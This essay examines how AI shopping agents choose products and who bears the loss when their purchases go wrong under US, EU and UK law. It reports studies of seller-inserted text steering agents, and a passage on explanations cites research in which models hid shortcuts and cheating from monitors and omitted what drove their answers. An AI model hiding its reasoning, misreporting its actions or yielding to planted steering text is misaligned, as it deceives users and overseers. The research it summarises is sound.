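The order in which offers arrive can also affect an agent's choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market from Microsoft in which customers' agents search for invented restaurants and contractors, exchange messages with those businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay. Every model tested was severely biased towards the first proposal, which gave a fast response an advantage of 10 to 30 times over a good one.

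Taking the first acceptable offer makes sense when waiting causes problems, but waiting a few seconds for a second reply would barely inconvenience an agent's user. If the unrated seller's software replied just before the shop with the returnable pair did, the shopper might never hear of the shop's offer. Bansal and colleagues published these results in October 2025, so the models they tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be more likely to wait.

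Agents that browse can also settle too early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents in shops designed to steer them. In one comparison, the researchers moved an inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top of the results and changed nothing else. When the product was in its normal place, agents looked at it in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. When it was in the sponsored slot, they looked at it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The move therefore changed both whether agents looked at the product and how they judged it once they had.

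### Labels, ratings and paid placement

The penalty for "Sponsored" labels in ACES is consistent with the CAVEAT result, because an agent can discount advertising and still favour the advertiser. The label makes a product slightly less credible, but the better position the advertiser pays for outweighs that. As the last row of the table shows, a product that moved up a row did better in all three models than it had before, even with the label.

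The incentives of the company that runs an agent also influence its choices more than a label on a shop's page does. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models on booking flights when the user's interests clashed with the platform's. Fifteen favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. A shopper who knew only that agents distrust adverts would have expected them to avoid the sponsored flights.

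In an experiment by Cherep and colleagues, a single cue could decide which product a model chose. In pairs of similar products, 14 of the 17 models strongly favoured the one with the higher rating, mostly by 30 to 80 percentage points. When the ratings were equal, price became the deciding cue, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 points. When the prices were equal too, a line of text under the product's name could decide the choice. The most effective line was a claim, inserted by the researchers, that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site.

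They also gave the original pairs to 30 people, who made 50 choices each. Ratings shifted people's choices by 5 points, price by 9.4 and the inserted lines by 9.9, but only the effect of the inserted lines was statistically significant. The sample was small and the people weren't buying anything for themselves, so the exact ratio between the human and machine effects is uncertain. An agent told only to choose "the best product" has to base its choice on something, so a strong response to ratings and price isn't a fault in itself. A strong response to the inserted lines is more worrying, because an unverified sentence tells the agent little about the shoes.

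One of the ten lines, "This product cannot be returned—Final sale," made agents less likely to choose a product, so they do take returns into account when the page mentions them. In an example from Cherep and colleagues, the agent copied the final-sale notice for a pair of headphones into its working notes, next to the price and rating. An agent buying the running shoes could likewise have the crucial fact in its notes and still leave it out of the prompt.

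### Sellers who write for agents

Sellers can exploit these tendencies without paying for a better position. Allouah and colleagues picked one product in each category and gave a second AI model, acting for the seller, the product's features and its competitors' sales figures. They had this model rewrite the product's title and told it not to invent features. They then tested the same 200 shuffled pages with the old title and the new one.

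On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had very large effects. A desk pad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1 after its title, which began "Leather Desk Pad Protector, Mouse Pad, Office Desk Mat", was replaced with one that began "Large PU Leather Desk Pad, Non-Slip Waterproof". The new title gained only about 5 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and had no clear effect with Gemini.

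The desk pad's new title was accurate, and a clearer title can help both human and AI buyers. But the desk pad gained sales at its competitors' expense even though none of the products had changed. Similarly, a seller of running shoes might move "wide" to the front of the title, and the agent could then prefer those shoes to a better pair whose maker mentions the width further down.

Higher reasoning effort protects agents less against text written to steer them than against the influence of a product's position. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) tested such text by delivering it to agents through a search tool. For most models and product types, higher effort had little or no effect on whether the steering worked. Sellers could still steer models much newer than those in ACES, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

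### When the company updates the model

An update can change an agent's habits overnight, even after a shopper has spent a year learning them. During a study by Allouah and colleagues, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final version. With the same catalogue, the office lamp and toilet paper that the model chose most often changed, and one fitness watch's share fell by 25 percentage points. The preview's slight bias toward the bottom row was replaced by a bias toward the top.

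The team later tested three newer models, listed on a project poster by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues as Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. *Agent Visibility Is Model-Dependent*, an Agile Brand Guide article for marketers, reports some of the results. Claude Sonnet 4 had chosen one Fitbit watch about 45% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose it about 77% of the time. The same watch's share fell from 25% with GPT-4.1 to 6% with GPT-5.1. The position that GPT-4.1 had favored most was also the one GPT-5.1 favored least.

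Newer models have eliminated or nearly eliminated some errors. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5, from 2024, failed to choose the cheaper one 64% of the time, GPT-4.1 failed 9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never failed. According to Agile Brand Guide, by December 2025 the latest models almost never failed tests in which one product was plainly cheaper or better rated.

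Progress on those tests doesn't carry over to trade-offs. There is no correct answer to whether a returnable pair is worth $6 more than a final-sale pair, so a more capable model won't necessarily choose as the shopper would.

### The reason an agent gives

If the shopper asks why the agent chose the $108 shoes, she will get a fluent answer, perhaps that they were the cheapest wide pair it found. That may be true and still not be why the agent chose them. If it would have picked another pair had these shoes been fifth in the list, their position was part of the cause, whether or not the answer mentions it.

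A language model writes an explanation of its choice the same way it writes any other text. The explanation might describe the process that led to the choice or what would usually justify such a choice. These are often the same, so it is hard to spot the cases where they differ.

In ACES, the agents had to explain their reasoning before every choice. Allouah and colleagues read the explanations from failed tests that had a single right answer. Some agents hadn't noticed that one product was cheaper or better rated. Others identified the best product but chose a different one without giving a reason. A third group gave reasons, such as that the low price was probably a display error or that another product had the "standard" price. A shopper might well accept "probably a pricing error", especially if she saw only that explanation and not the eight identical products.

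The agents in CAVEAT often said that they had searched enough, both when they chose the best product and when they chose a worse one, so the statement did little to show whether an agent had chosen well.

An agent's explanations provide some evidence of why it chose a product. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o list the factors mentioned in their agents' reasoning and notes. How often the agents mentioned ratings, price and the inserted lines matched the measured effects fairly well. But the researchers warn that the reasoning may not reflect the real decision process and that GPT-4o may have misread it, and they put more trust in the experiments.

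There is direct evidence from outside shopping that a model's explanation can omit what influenced its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but when explaining their answers they consistently left out the pattern and gave other reasons for choosing A. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern was an influence much like a product's position on a page.

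Training can make omissions worse. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had found a similar pattern in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks, it learned to hide its intent and often kept cheating.

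The shortcuts had nothing to do with shopping, but a company could make a similar mistake with its purchasing agent. Suppose it penalised the agent whenever it gave "this was the first result" as a reason. The agent might learn to compare more products, or it might learn to stop mentioning the order. Customers reading its explanations would see the same improvement in both cases.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

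Even an accurate explanation helps only if it leads the shopper to accept good purchases and refuse bad ones. An explanation that makes her more willing to accept every purchase raises her trust without improving her decisions.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people use AI advice. People judged whether reviews were positive or negative and answered law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their performance, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

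This seems at odds with Hossain and colleagues' approval screens, where more information helped people refuse bad requests. The difference is probably that those screens let people compare the agent's action with the user's own restrictions. A shopper can't do that with an explanation that the shoes "offer the best balance of comfort and value." If the agent tells her that the seller's page lists the shoes as final sale, she can compare that with her restrictions and check the page without trusting the agent's account of itself.

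An agent that talks can also persuade. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) had people choose eBooks, some of which the researchers had randomly marked as sponsored. According to a summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the 2,012 participants across two experiments picked sponsored books substantially more often when an AI assistant promoted them than when a search page merely placed them. When participants were offered a dollar in place of their book, the share who kept the book didn't differ significantly between groups. Perhaps the promoted books were just as good, or perhaps the offer was too crude a test to detect a slightly worse book.

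Judging the agent by its results is hard too. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents trade their belongings. In two of the four versions of the market, each person's agent ran on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, assigned at random. On average, Opus paid $2.45 less than Haiku for the same item, and the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one version and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

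The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading things like snowboards and ping-pong balls, and some may have cared more about the items than the prices. Still, each person saw the deals from all four versions, whereas a real shopper, like the one with the running shoes, sees only one product at one price.

### What could the shopper check?

She can't inspect the cause of the choice, but she can ask for things that don't depend on the agent's account of its motives.

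| Request | What it might reveal about the shoes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The pairs the agent rejected | A returnable wide pair lost by $6 | Pairs the agent never opened |
| The evidence that they are wide | The page gives a measurement, or only the word "wide" | Whether the page is accurate |
| Any payment for placement or sale | The seller paid for a slot at the top | Whether the payment changed the choice |
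| A second run with the order reversed | The agent now picks the $114 pair | Whether it switched because of the order or by chance |

The rejected pairs are the most useful of these for a shopper with one minute to spare, because she would see the $114 pair and immediately wonder why it cost more. But an agent that chooses which rejected pairs to show can also influence her decision. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) argues that an assistant can rank the best option correctly and still cause a harmful switch through the alternative it shows beside that option. A pair at $119 with poor reviews would make the final-sale shoes look like a bargain. The shopper would be safer setting the rule for the comparison herself, such as "also show me the cheapest wide pair I can return".

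To check the width, she should ask the agent for a link to the page or the exact words on it. A summary such as "customers confirm a roomy fit" might be based on two reviews or none. Paid placement is harder to check because she depends on someone disclosing it. A "Sponsored" label on the shop's page may not be included in the agent's prompt, and if the agent's company earns a commission, she has no page to check.

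The instructions a shopper gives the agent beforehand may matter more than any of these checks. When Allouah and colleagues told agents that the user was price-sensitive, the advantage of the "Overall Pick" label almost disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and the position effects shrank but didn't vanish. Stating a preference therefore did more than telling the agent what to ignore. Adding "I need to be able to return them" to the request would probably work the same way.

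An agent may take a shopper's stated preference too literally. In Cherep and colleagues' tests, a stated preference tended to override other factors instead of being weighed against them. Agents told that the user was on a tight budget chose the cheaper product and largely disregarded its rating. Similarly, a shopper who mentions only returns could end up with shoes that are returnable but that she doesn't want to keep.

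### Why one purchase can't reveal a bias

If the shopper asks the agent to choose again in the same conversation, it can see its first answer and may repeat it. She would do better to start a new conversation, paste in the same shortlist in reverse order and ask for a choice.

Suppose she does this with two equally good pairs, and the agent picks whichever comes first both times. This is some evidence of a bias towards the first option, but far too little to settle the matter. An agent that takes the first option 65% of the time would do this in 42% of tests (0.65 × 0.65), and one that chose at random would do it in 25%. If the agent instead picks the same pair both times, she has learned that order didn't decide this choice, but little about whether it will affect the next one.

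With 200 runs in random order, the two agents are easy to tell apart. The biased one would take the first option about 130 times, while the unbiased one would take it about 100 times and very rarely more than 120. Smaller biases need more runs. A tester would need roughly 500 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the 56.3% rate in *A Cue's Hidden Price*.

A shopper who approves three purchases a week would take more than three years to reach 500, and by then the company would have replaced the agent's model several times. She also couldn't tell from her records whether the agent chose products for their position or their quality. Shops tend to put popular and well-reviewed products at the top, so a good agent would often choose the top listing too. Only shuffling the order of the listings would separate the two effects.

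Researchers or an independent auditor can run 500 choices with the products in shuffled order, without buying anything. If they tested the version and effort setting she uses, the shopper could learn from their results that her agent tends to favour whatever comes first, but not whether that was why it picked the $108 shoes.

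## Who bears the loss, and what can the buyer undo?

A shopper who can't find out why her agent picked the $108 shoes may not mind if she can send them back. Returns, refunds and payment disputes give her some control after the sale, though how much depends on where she lives, how she paid and what the agent bought. According to Chargeflow (2026), which sells tools for handling payment disputes, no law written for purchases by agents was in force in the US, the EU or the UK in November 2026, so older laws have to cover these purchases.

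Three mistakes, none involving fraud, test those laws. In the first, the agent buys running shoes in the wrong size. In the second, it pays $150 after the shopper set a limit of $120. In the third, it books a non-refundable $408 hotel room twice, much as Muse did with a journalist's stay.

For each mistake, contract law determines whether the shopper owes the seller the money, and payment law determines whether her bank must refund it. A refund from the bank doesn't necessarily cancel the contract, so the seller could still pursue her for the price.

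### Does the agent's purchase bind her?

The main US text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, though New York has not. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under UETA, two such programs can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing. According to the official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. The comments treat the program as a tool, whose user is generally responsible for its results.

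On this reading, all three mistakes bind the shopper. But UETA's drafters also foresaw programs that could learn from experience and act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. Today's purchasing agents fit that description far better than anything on sale in 1999. The drafters didn't explain in their comment what should change for the user, so she could cite it to argue that she isn't bound, but it doesn't give her an established defence.

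The law of human agents might free a buyer from a purchase that her software made above her price limit. If she sent a friend to buy shoes for at most $120 and he agreed to pay $150, the deal would bind her only if he had apparent authority, meaning that her own conduct had led the shop to reasonably believe he could agree to that price. Whether these rules apply to software is disputed. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, notes that the standard definition of an agent assumes someone who can consent to act for another person and owe that person loyalty. Even if the rules did apply, a shop that had never heard of the $120 limit could argue that she gave the software apparent authority by giving it her card and letting it shop.

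In Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, two lawyers from Ballard Spahr say they expect courts to extend laws such as UETA to AI agents, but they warn retailers not to assume that every purchase an agent makes will be enforceable against the agent's user.

European law may protect her better in the $150 case. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, explains that most European civil codes bind a person only to what her representative does within the authority she gave, again with an exception for apparent authority. Rida applies this to AI agents, though they have no legal personality. The EU's new digital identity wallets could help by carrying a statement such as "may purchase up to €100 on behalf of Y". A shop that could check this statement but ignored it would find it harder to rely on apparent authority.

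None of this helps a shopper who receives the wrong size unless she told the agent the right one. If the agent had to guess, it probably acted within its authority even if it guessed wrong.

### An error rule for the other side's agent

UETA's rule for correcting errors covers mistakes a person makes herself, rather than mistakes her AI agent makes. Suppose a person shopping on a website types 10 pairs when she wants one. She can cancel if the shop's system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, but she must notify the shop promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

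The rule applies only when a human makes an error while dealing with the electronic agent of "another person". Neither condition is met when the shopper's own agent orders the wrong size. The comments classify a mistake by the program itself as a system error and mostly leave it to the general law of mistake.

The rule could apply if she shops through a retailer's own agent, such as Alexa for Shopping on Amazon, and types the wrong size, because she would have made a human error in dealing with the shop's agent. It would not apply if the agent chose the wrong size after she typed the right one. The retailer can also avoid the rule by showing her a confirmation screen where she can correct the order.

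A separate provision covers buyers and sellers who have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If only one side follows the procedure, that side can escape the effects of an error it would have caught. A shop that agreed to check signed mandates and then ignored the list of permitted items might fall under this provision. But the provision concerns errors in transmitting a record, which may not include an agent's poor choice of shoes.

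That leaves the law of mistake. According to UETA's comments, one party's mistake can be enough to undo a deal if that party did not bear the risk of the mistake and the other had reason to know of it. A shop has no reason to know that a customer ordered shoes a size too big. But a hotel that receives two bookings in one name, for the same nights, a few minutes apart has at least some reason to suspect a mistake, though it could answer that families often book two rooms. The mistake argument against the hotel is probably the shopper's best argument in US contract law across the three cases, but hiring a lawyer to make it could easily cost more than $408.

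### Can a US bank call the payment authorised?

Regulation E limits what a customer can lose to unauthorised debit card payments and electronic transfers from her bank account. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the limit is $50 if she reports the payment within two days of discovering it and $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that, there is no limit. The bank has the burden of proving that she authorised the payment.

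BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a payment as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it. The definition excludes payments by anyone to whom she has given her card or another means of access to the account, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer make payments from the account.

The exclusion matters most when someone exceeds the authority the consumer gave them. In its official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, gives the example of a family member or co-worker who does this with the consumer's card. The consumer is "fully liable" for those payments until she notifies the bank. If she gave her nephew her debit card and told him to spend $120, and he spent $150, she would be liable for the full $150.

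Lawyers disagree about whether the same applies to an AI agent. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, calls the question "largely settled" in disputes with a bank. Goodwin argues that a user who gives her credentials to a person or an AI is responsible for what follows, unless she has told the bank to stop or the bank broke its own security procedures. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that AI agents could "dramatically increase bank liability". The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question as open, even though its members would benefit from Goodwin's answer.

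The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits "person" to a human being or an organisation, and a program is neither. A consumer could argue that, if the exclusion covers only persons, giving a card to a program would not trigger it.

A weakness of this argument is that the definition of an unauthorised payment also requires a "person other than the consumer" to have initiated it. If the program isn't a person, a bank can reply that the consumer made the payment herself with a tool, and UETA would treat the payment the same way. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, the exclusion still applies because she gave that company her card. When a shopper knowingly connects her card, Goodwin's conclusion therefore seems the stronger reading of the text, but Chargeflow notes that regulators have not yet applied the test to AI agents.

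One-time card numbers probably don't change this, because Regulation E's definition of an access device includes any "card, code, or other means of access" to the account that the consumer may use to make payments.

Telling an agent to stop doesn't count as notice to the bank, so a shopper whose agent has gone wrong should contact her bank as well as change the agent's settings. She would be in a better position if a criminal had taken over the agent, because the CFPB treats a payment as unauthorised when someone obtained the means of access by fraud or robbery. Even then, the bank might argue that she had given the agent access willingly.

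The three cases differ a little on the requirement that she receive no benefit. If she wears the shoes that cost $30 too much, she has clearly benefited. A second hotel room for the same nights is useless to a person travelling alone, so she would meet that part of the definition, but she would still have to win the argument about authority.

### Why a credit card gives her more room

For credit cards, Regulation Z limits a cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, and the card issuer has to prove authorisation. But use counts as authorised if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin considers this arguably broad enough to cover an agent that exceeds its instructions.

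Her advantage comes from another part of the credit card law, which lets her dispute a charge for goods or services that she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. Goodwin thinks this gives her more room to back out of an agent's purchase. It would help most if the shop sent something other than what the agent ordered. If the agent ordered the wrong size and the shop sent it, the shop delivered as agreed, and she would have to argue that she never accepted the shoes, which would be easier if she had left them in the box.

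The card networks add their own protections. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, all the major ones voluntarily waive the cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments. They also provide for chargebacks, which take the money back from the shop's bank. In *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), Davis Wright Tremaine expects people whose agents book the wrong hotel to try a chargeback or a return.

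Chargebacks may work better for shoppers than the law suggests. Ballard Spahr lawyers, writing in Total Retail, predict more disputes that merchants will struggle to contest, because an agent separates the decision to buy from the payment and leaves the merchant with little proof that the customer wanted the item. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* argues that the payment networks' private rules will shape the outcome of disputes long before any court does. But the networks can change these rules without legislation, and shops that lose too many disputes may refuse to sell to agents.

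The protections also depend on how the agent pays. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may choose new payment systems, including some based on cryptocurrency, that lack the card networks' refund rights. The danger is real, though banks have a reason to stress it because they earn fees from cards. A shopper can reduce it by telling her agent to pay only by credit card or, better, by giving it no other way to pay.

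### Europe ties approval to an amount and a payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive requires strong customer authentication before most online payments, and the UK has similar rules. The customer must prove who she is with at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint).

For an online payment, the check must also produce a code that works only for a specific amount and payee. If either changes, the code becomes invalid. A shopper who approves a $120 payment to one shop has therefore not approved a $150 payment, or a payment to another shop. She sets a new enforced limit with each purchase.

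The code doesn't cover the size, the returns policy or whether she has already booked the room. It stops the $150 purchase only if she reads the amount and refuses. If she approves a screen showing $150, she will find it hard to argue later that having told the agent $120 makes the payment unauthorised. Similarly, if an agent reports that the first hotel payment failed, she may well authenticate the second, and both payments are then valid.

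Some payments can also go through without the full check, such as small ones, payments to companies she has listed as trusted, and charges a shop makes under an earlier agreement. An agent using a shop account with such an agreement might never trigger the check.

In *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, Downes, who writes for the UK consumer group Which?, says Britain lacks fully autonomous agents largely because payment rules require "active consent" at the point of sale. Meta's promise to ask British users of Muse about each purchase fits that explanation. The rules make an agent less likely to buy something its user didn't expect, but they rely on the approval prompt and so share its weaknesses.

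### Fourteen days to change her mind

European consumers are much better off after the sale, at least when they buy goods. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from BEUC, the EU's umbrella group for consumer organisations, describes the right of withdrawal as the right to cancel a purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. For goods bought online, the 14 days start when the parcel arrives. The UK kept the same right after leaving the EU. The buyer may have to pay for return postage.

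The shopper can return the wrong size, or the $150 pair even if she approved the price, so nobody has to decide whether the agent exceeded its authority. A shop can't remove this right by labelling an ordinary pair "final sale". The $108 shoes are therefore a much smaller risk for a shopper in Paris or London than for one in Chicago, who depends on the shop's policy because federal law gives her no general right to return an online purchase.

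The right has exceptions, and one covers the hotel. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive and UK law both exclude accommodation for specific dates, along with services such as car hire, catering and leisure activities on a set date. The exception is reasonable, because a hotel that learns of a cancellation the day before may be unable to resell the room. But it removes the buyer's easiest remedy for one of the purchases where an agent's mistake costs most.

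A shopper with two rooms might also try to show that the order doesn't bind her. As CMS explains, UK rules require an online shop to give the consumer key information immediately before she orders, and to have her explicitly acknowledge that the order obliges her to pay, usually with a clearly labelled button. If the shop doesn't obtain that acknowledgement, the order doesn't bind her, and EU law has the same rule. If an agent presses the button by itself, she could argue that she never acknowledged anything.

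The hotel would reply that it labelled its button correctly and could not know whether a person or an agent was pressing it. CMS suggests that regulators might let a shop give the required information to the agent instead of the consumer, just as a personal assistant can shop with an employer's card. CMS calls the answers "uncertain and untested". If courts accept the shopper's argument, she could get out of almost any purchase that her agent made alone, and few shops would want to sell to agents.

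### When the card company shares the blame

In the UK, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company jointly responsible with the seller if the seller breaks the contract or misrepresents what it is selling. Downes says it applies to items priced from £100 to £30,000, so the $108 shoes would probably be too cheap to qualify. Section 75 doesn't cover debit cards, so their users have only chargeback, which is a card-network procedure and not a legal right.

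Section 75 does little to help with the three mistakes, whatever the price, because in each case the seller supplied what the agent ordered. The protection would matter if the shop never sent the shoes or had described a narrow pair as wide.

Downes adds that nobody yet knows whether Section 75 and chargeback will apply to purchases made on an AI platform or after its recommendation. Section 75 depends on a close link between the buyer, the card company and the seller. If the platform takes the payment and passes it on, that link may break, and the buyer could lose the protection even when the seller is at fault.

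### Could the agent's maker have to pay?

The seller and the bank did nothing wrong in the three cases, so the company behind the agent is the most natural target. UK regulators have gone furthest in addressing companies that use AI agents. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on 9 March, tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed it. They should train it to respect customers' rights, check its work regularly and correct problems quickly. Businesses that break consumer law can face fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and the CMA may make them compensate customers. The guidance is not binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) points out, though the laws behind it are.

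The guidance concerns agents that businesses use to deal with customers, for tasks such as answering queries and processing refunds. In one example, which comes close to a shopping agent, a comparison service uses an AI agent to ask customers what they want and recommend the cheapest matching deals. The CMA expects the service's results to match the customer's criteria, and expects the service to disclose how it ranks them and any links with suppliers.

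Meta also provides a service when it offers Muse to a shopper, so it could plausibly have the same duties. But the CMA's example ends with a recommendation, and the guidance doesn't address whether an agent's purchase binds the shopper, whether a shop can meet its duty to inform her by informing her agent, or who refunds her when the agent disobeys.

CMS fills part of this gap with its own reading of the law. If an agent hallucinates or misreads an instruction, and this would lead the average consumer to buy something she otherwise wouldn't, the company providing the agent may have committed a misleading commercial practice. A false message that a hotel payment has failed looks like an example. CMS adds that a blanket exclusion of liability in the company's terms would be unfair and unenforceable, and that consumers could claim damages.

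The Consumer Bankers Association reports that participants in its 2025 symposium, who included bankers, regulators and consumer advocates, doubted that many American consumers would bring small claims against the makers of agents. Legal costs can exceed the loss, and most online services have arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. Strict product liability covers injuries from dangerous products, so it would not cover an unwanted pair of shoes. Participants saw more promise in federal rules against unfair and deceptive practices, for example if an agent hid its ties to a seller, but under those rules the regulator usually has to act first.

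New rules are unlikely to settle these questions soon. The Consumer Bankers Association found in January 2026 that US federal regulators had issued no specific guidance on agents' payments. The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) reports that in June Congressman Bill Foster was still asking what would happen legally when an agent's payment went wrong. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply only a year after the act enters into force. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists the act's effect on AI agents among the topics that still need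 study.

### The three mistakes compared

The table assumes that the shopper connected the agent to her card willingly and bought the shoes online from a business.

| Where and how she paid | Wrong size | $150 against a $120 limit | Non-refundable room booked twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, debit card | She depends on the shop's returns policy | Probably her loss if the shop refuses a return | Probably her loss, unless the hotel should have noticed the mistake |
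| US, credit card | The same, with some chance of a dispute if she hasn't accepted the shoes | Unsettled, and depends on apparent authority | Unsettled, with a weak claim because the hotel kept its promise |
| EU | She can return them within 14 days | She can return them within 14 days | No right of withdrawal, and it is unsettled whether the agent's click binds her |
| UK | She can return them within 14 days | She can return them within 14 days | As in the EU, with a possible claim against the agent's maker |

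The law is least certain in the situations where shoppers need it most. The journalist's double booking in California was resolved because hotel staff agreed to cancel a room.

### Can returns replace checking?

In the earlier formula for the value of a review, L was the loss from a bad purchase. Returns keep it small only if the shopper notices the problem in time. Let s be the share of bad purchases that she notices before the deadline, R the cost of returning one, and K her loss if she is stuck with it. Then:

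L = s·R + (1 − s)·K

Suppose a bad pair of $108 shoes is worthless to her and a return costs her $15 in postage and time. As before, 2% of the agent's proposals are bad, each review takes $0.17 worth of her attention, and she never refuses a good purchase. The next table shows what share of bad purchases she would have to catch for review to be worthwhile.

| Purchase | L | Detection rate needed |
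|---|---|---|
| Returnable shoes, and she notices every problem in time | $15 | 57% |
| Returnable shoes, and she notices 80% in time | $33.60 | 25% |
| Final-sale shoes | $108 | 8% |
| Non-refundable hotel room | $408 | 2% |

These inputs are illustrative, but the differences are large. If she can return the shoes and always notices what is wrong, glancing at the approval prompt is hardly worth her time. For the hotel room, checking the prompt would save her about $1.11 per booking for $0.17 of attention, even at the 13.6% detection rate of Anthropic's testers, who were reviewing coding commands, not purchases.

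Being able to return a purchase can therefore replace most of the review beforehand for ordinary goods whose faults are obvious on arrival, such as shoes in the wrong size. In the EU and the UK, the law lets shoppers return such goods. In the US, returns depend on the shop's policy, so a rule that lets the agent buy only returnable goods would replace much of the checking a shopper would otherwise do when the agent asks for approval.

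Being able to undo a purchase is a poor substitute for oversight when the buyer doesn't notice the fault, and overpaying often goes unnoticed. Small recurring charges cause a similar problem because they are easy to overlook, and the buyer may find the subscription months later.

Buyers can't count on undoing some purchases. The European right of withdrawal doesn't cover hotel rooms, event tickets or car hire for fixed dates, goods made to the buyer's specifications, or food that spoils quickly. US final sales and payments through systems without refund rights carry the same risk. An agent should stop and ask the buyer before making any of these purchases, even if the buyer lets it make all others alone.

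Heavy use could also make return policies less generous. Downes notes that many retailers already charge for returns. A shop that gets many returns of items bought by agents has a reason to charge more or block the agents. If that happens, R rises, and purchases that were safe to leave to the agent become worth checking again.

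## Who could check agents on the consumer's behalf?

Returns don't help with faults a shopper never notices, such as overpaying or an agent that habitually picks whichever product comes first. Someone who watches thousands of purchases could detect both. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, LaMontagne quotes the MIT researcher Peyman Shahidi on why people hire human brokers. A broker may cost less than doing the job oneself, know more, or have done that kind of transaction far more often than the customer ever will.

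An auditor, the company behind the agent, a second AI model or even the shop could do some of this checking for the consumer. How much each would help depends on what information it can access and who pays it.

### Labels that auditors verify

Law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher argue in The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* that consumer law assumes a person is deliberating at some point in a transaction. Truth-in-lending statements, for example, are meant for people to read, so they do little good if software makes the purchase. Bartholomew and Becher propose "algorithmic nutrition labels" for shopping agents. A label would show which sources the agent consults, whether it favours affiliated sellers and how it weights its recommendations. Third-party auditors would verify the labels, and the public could inspect them.

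A company can look up its own affiliations, but someone would have to measure how much weight an agent gives to factors such as a product's position, as Allouah and colleagues did with their mock shop. An honest label might therefore read, "In 1,000 tests with two equal products, this agent took the first one 65% of the time." A model update could make that figure wrong, so the label would have to name the model version, and the auditor would have to repeat the tests after each update.

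Auditors also need access. Outsiders can measure an agent's preference for the first listing by sending it to a mock shop, but they can't see the company's hidden instructions, its contracts with sellers or the effort setting that ordinary customers get. If the company supplies the agent for testing, it may supply a version that behaves better than the one customers use. Auditors could guard against that by also using the agent anonymously. They would need a legal right to inspect the company's accounts to see the commissions. Bartholomew and Becher don't specify who would pay the auditors, and an auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to investigate thoroughly.

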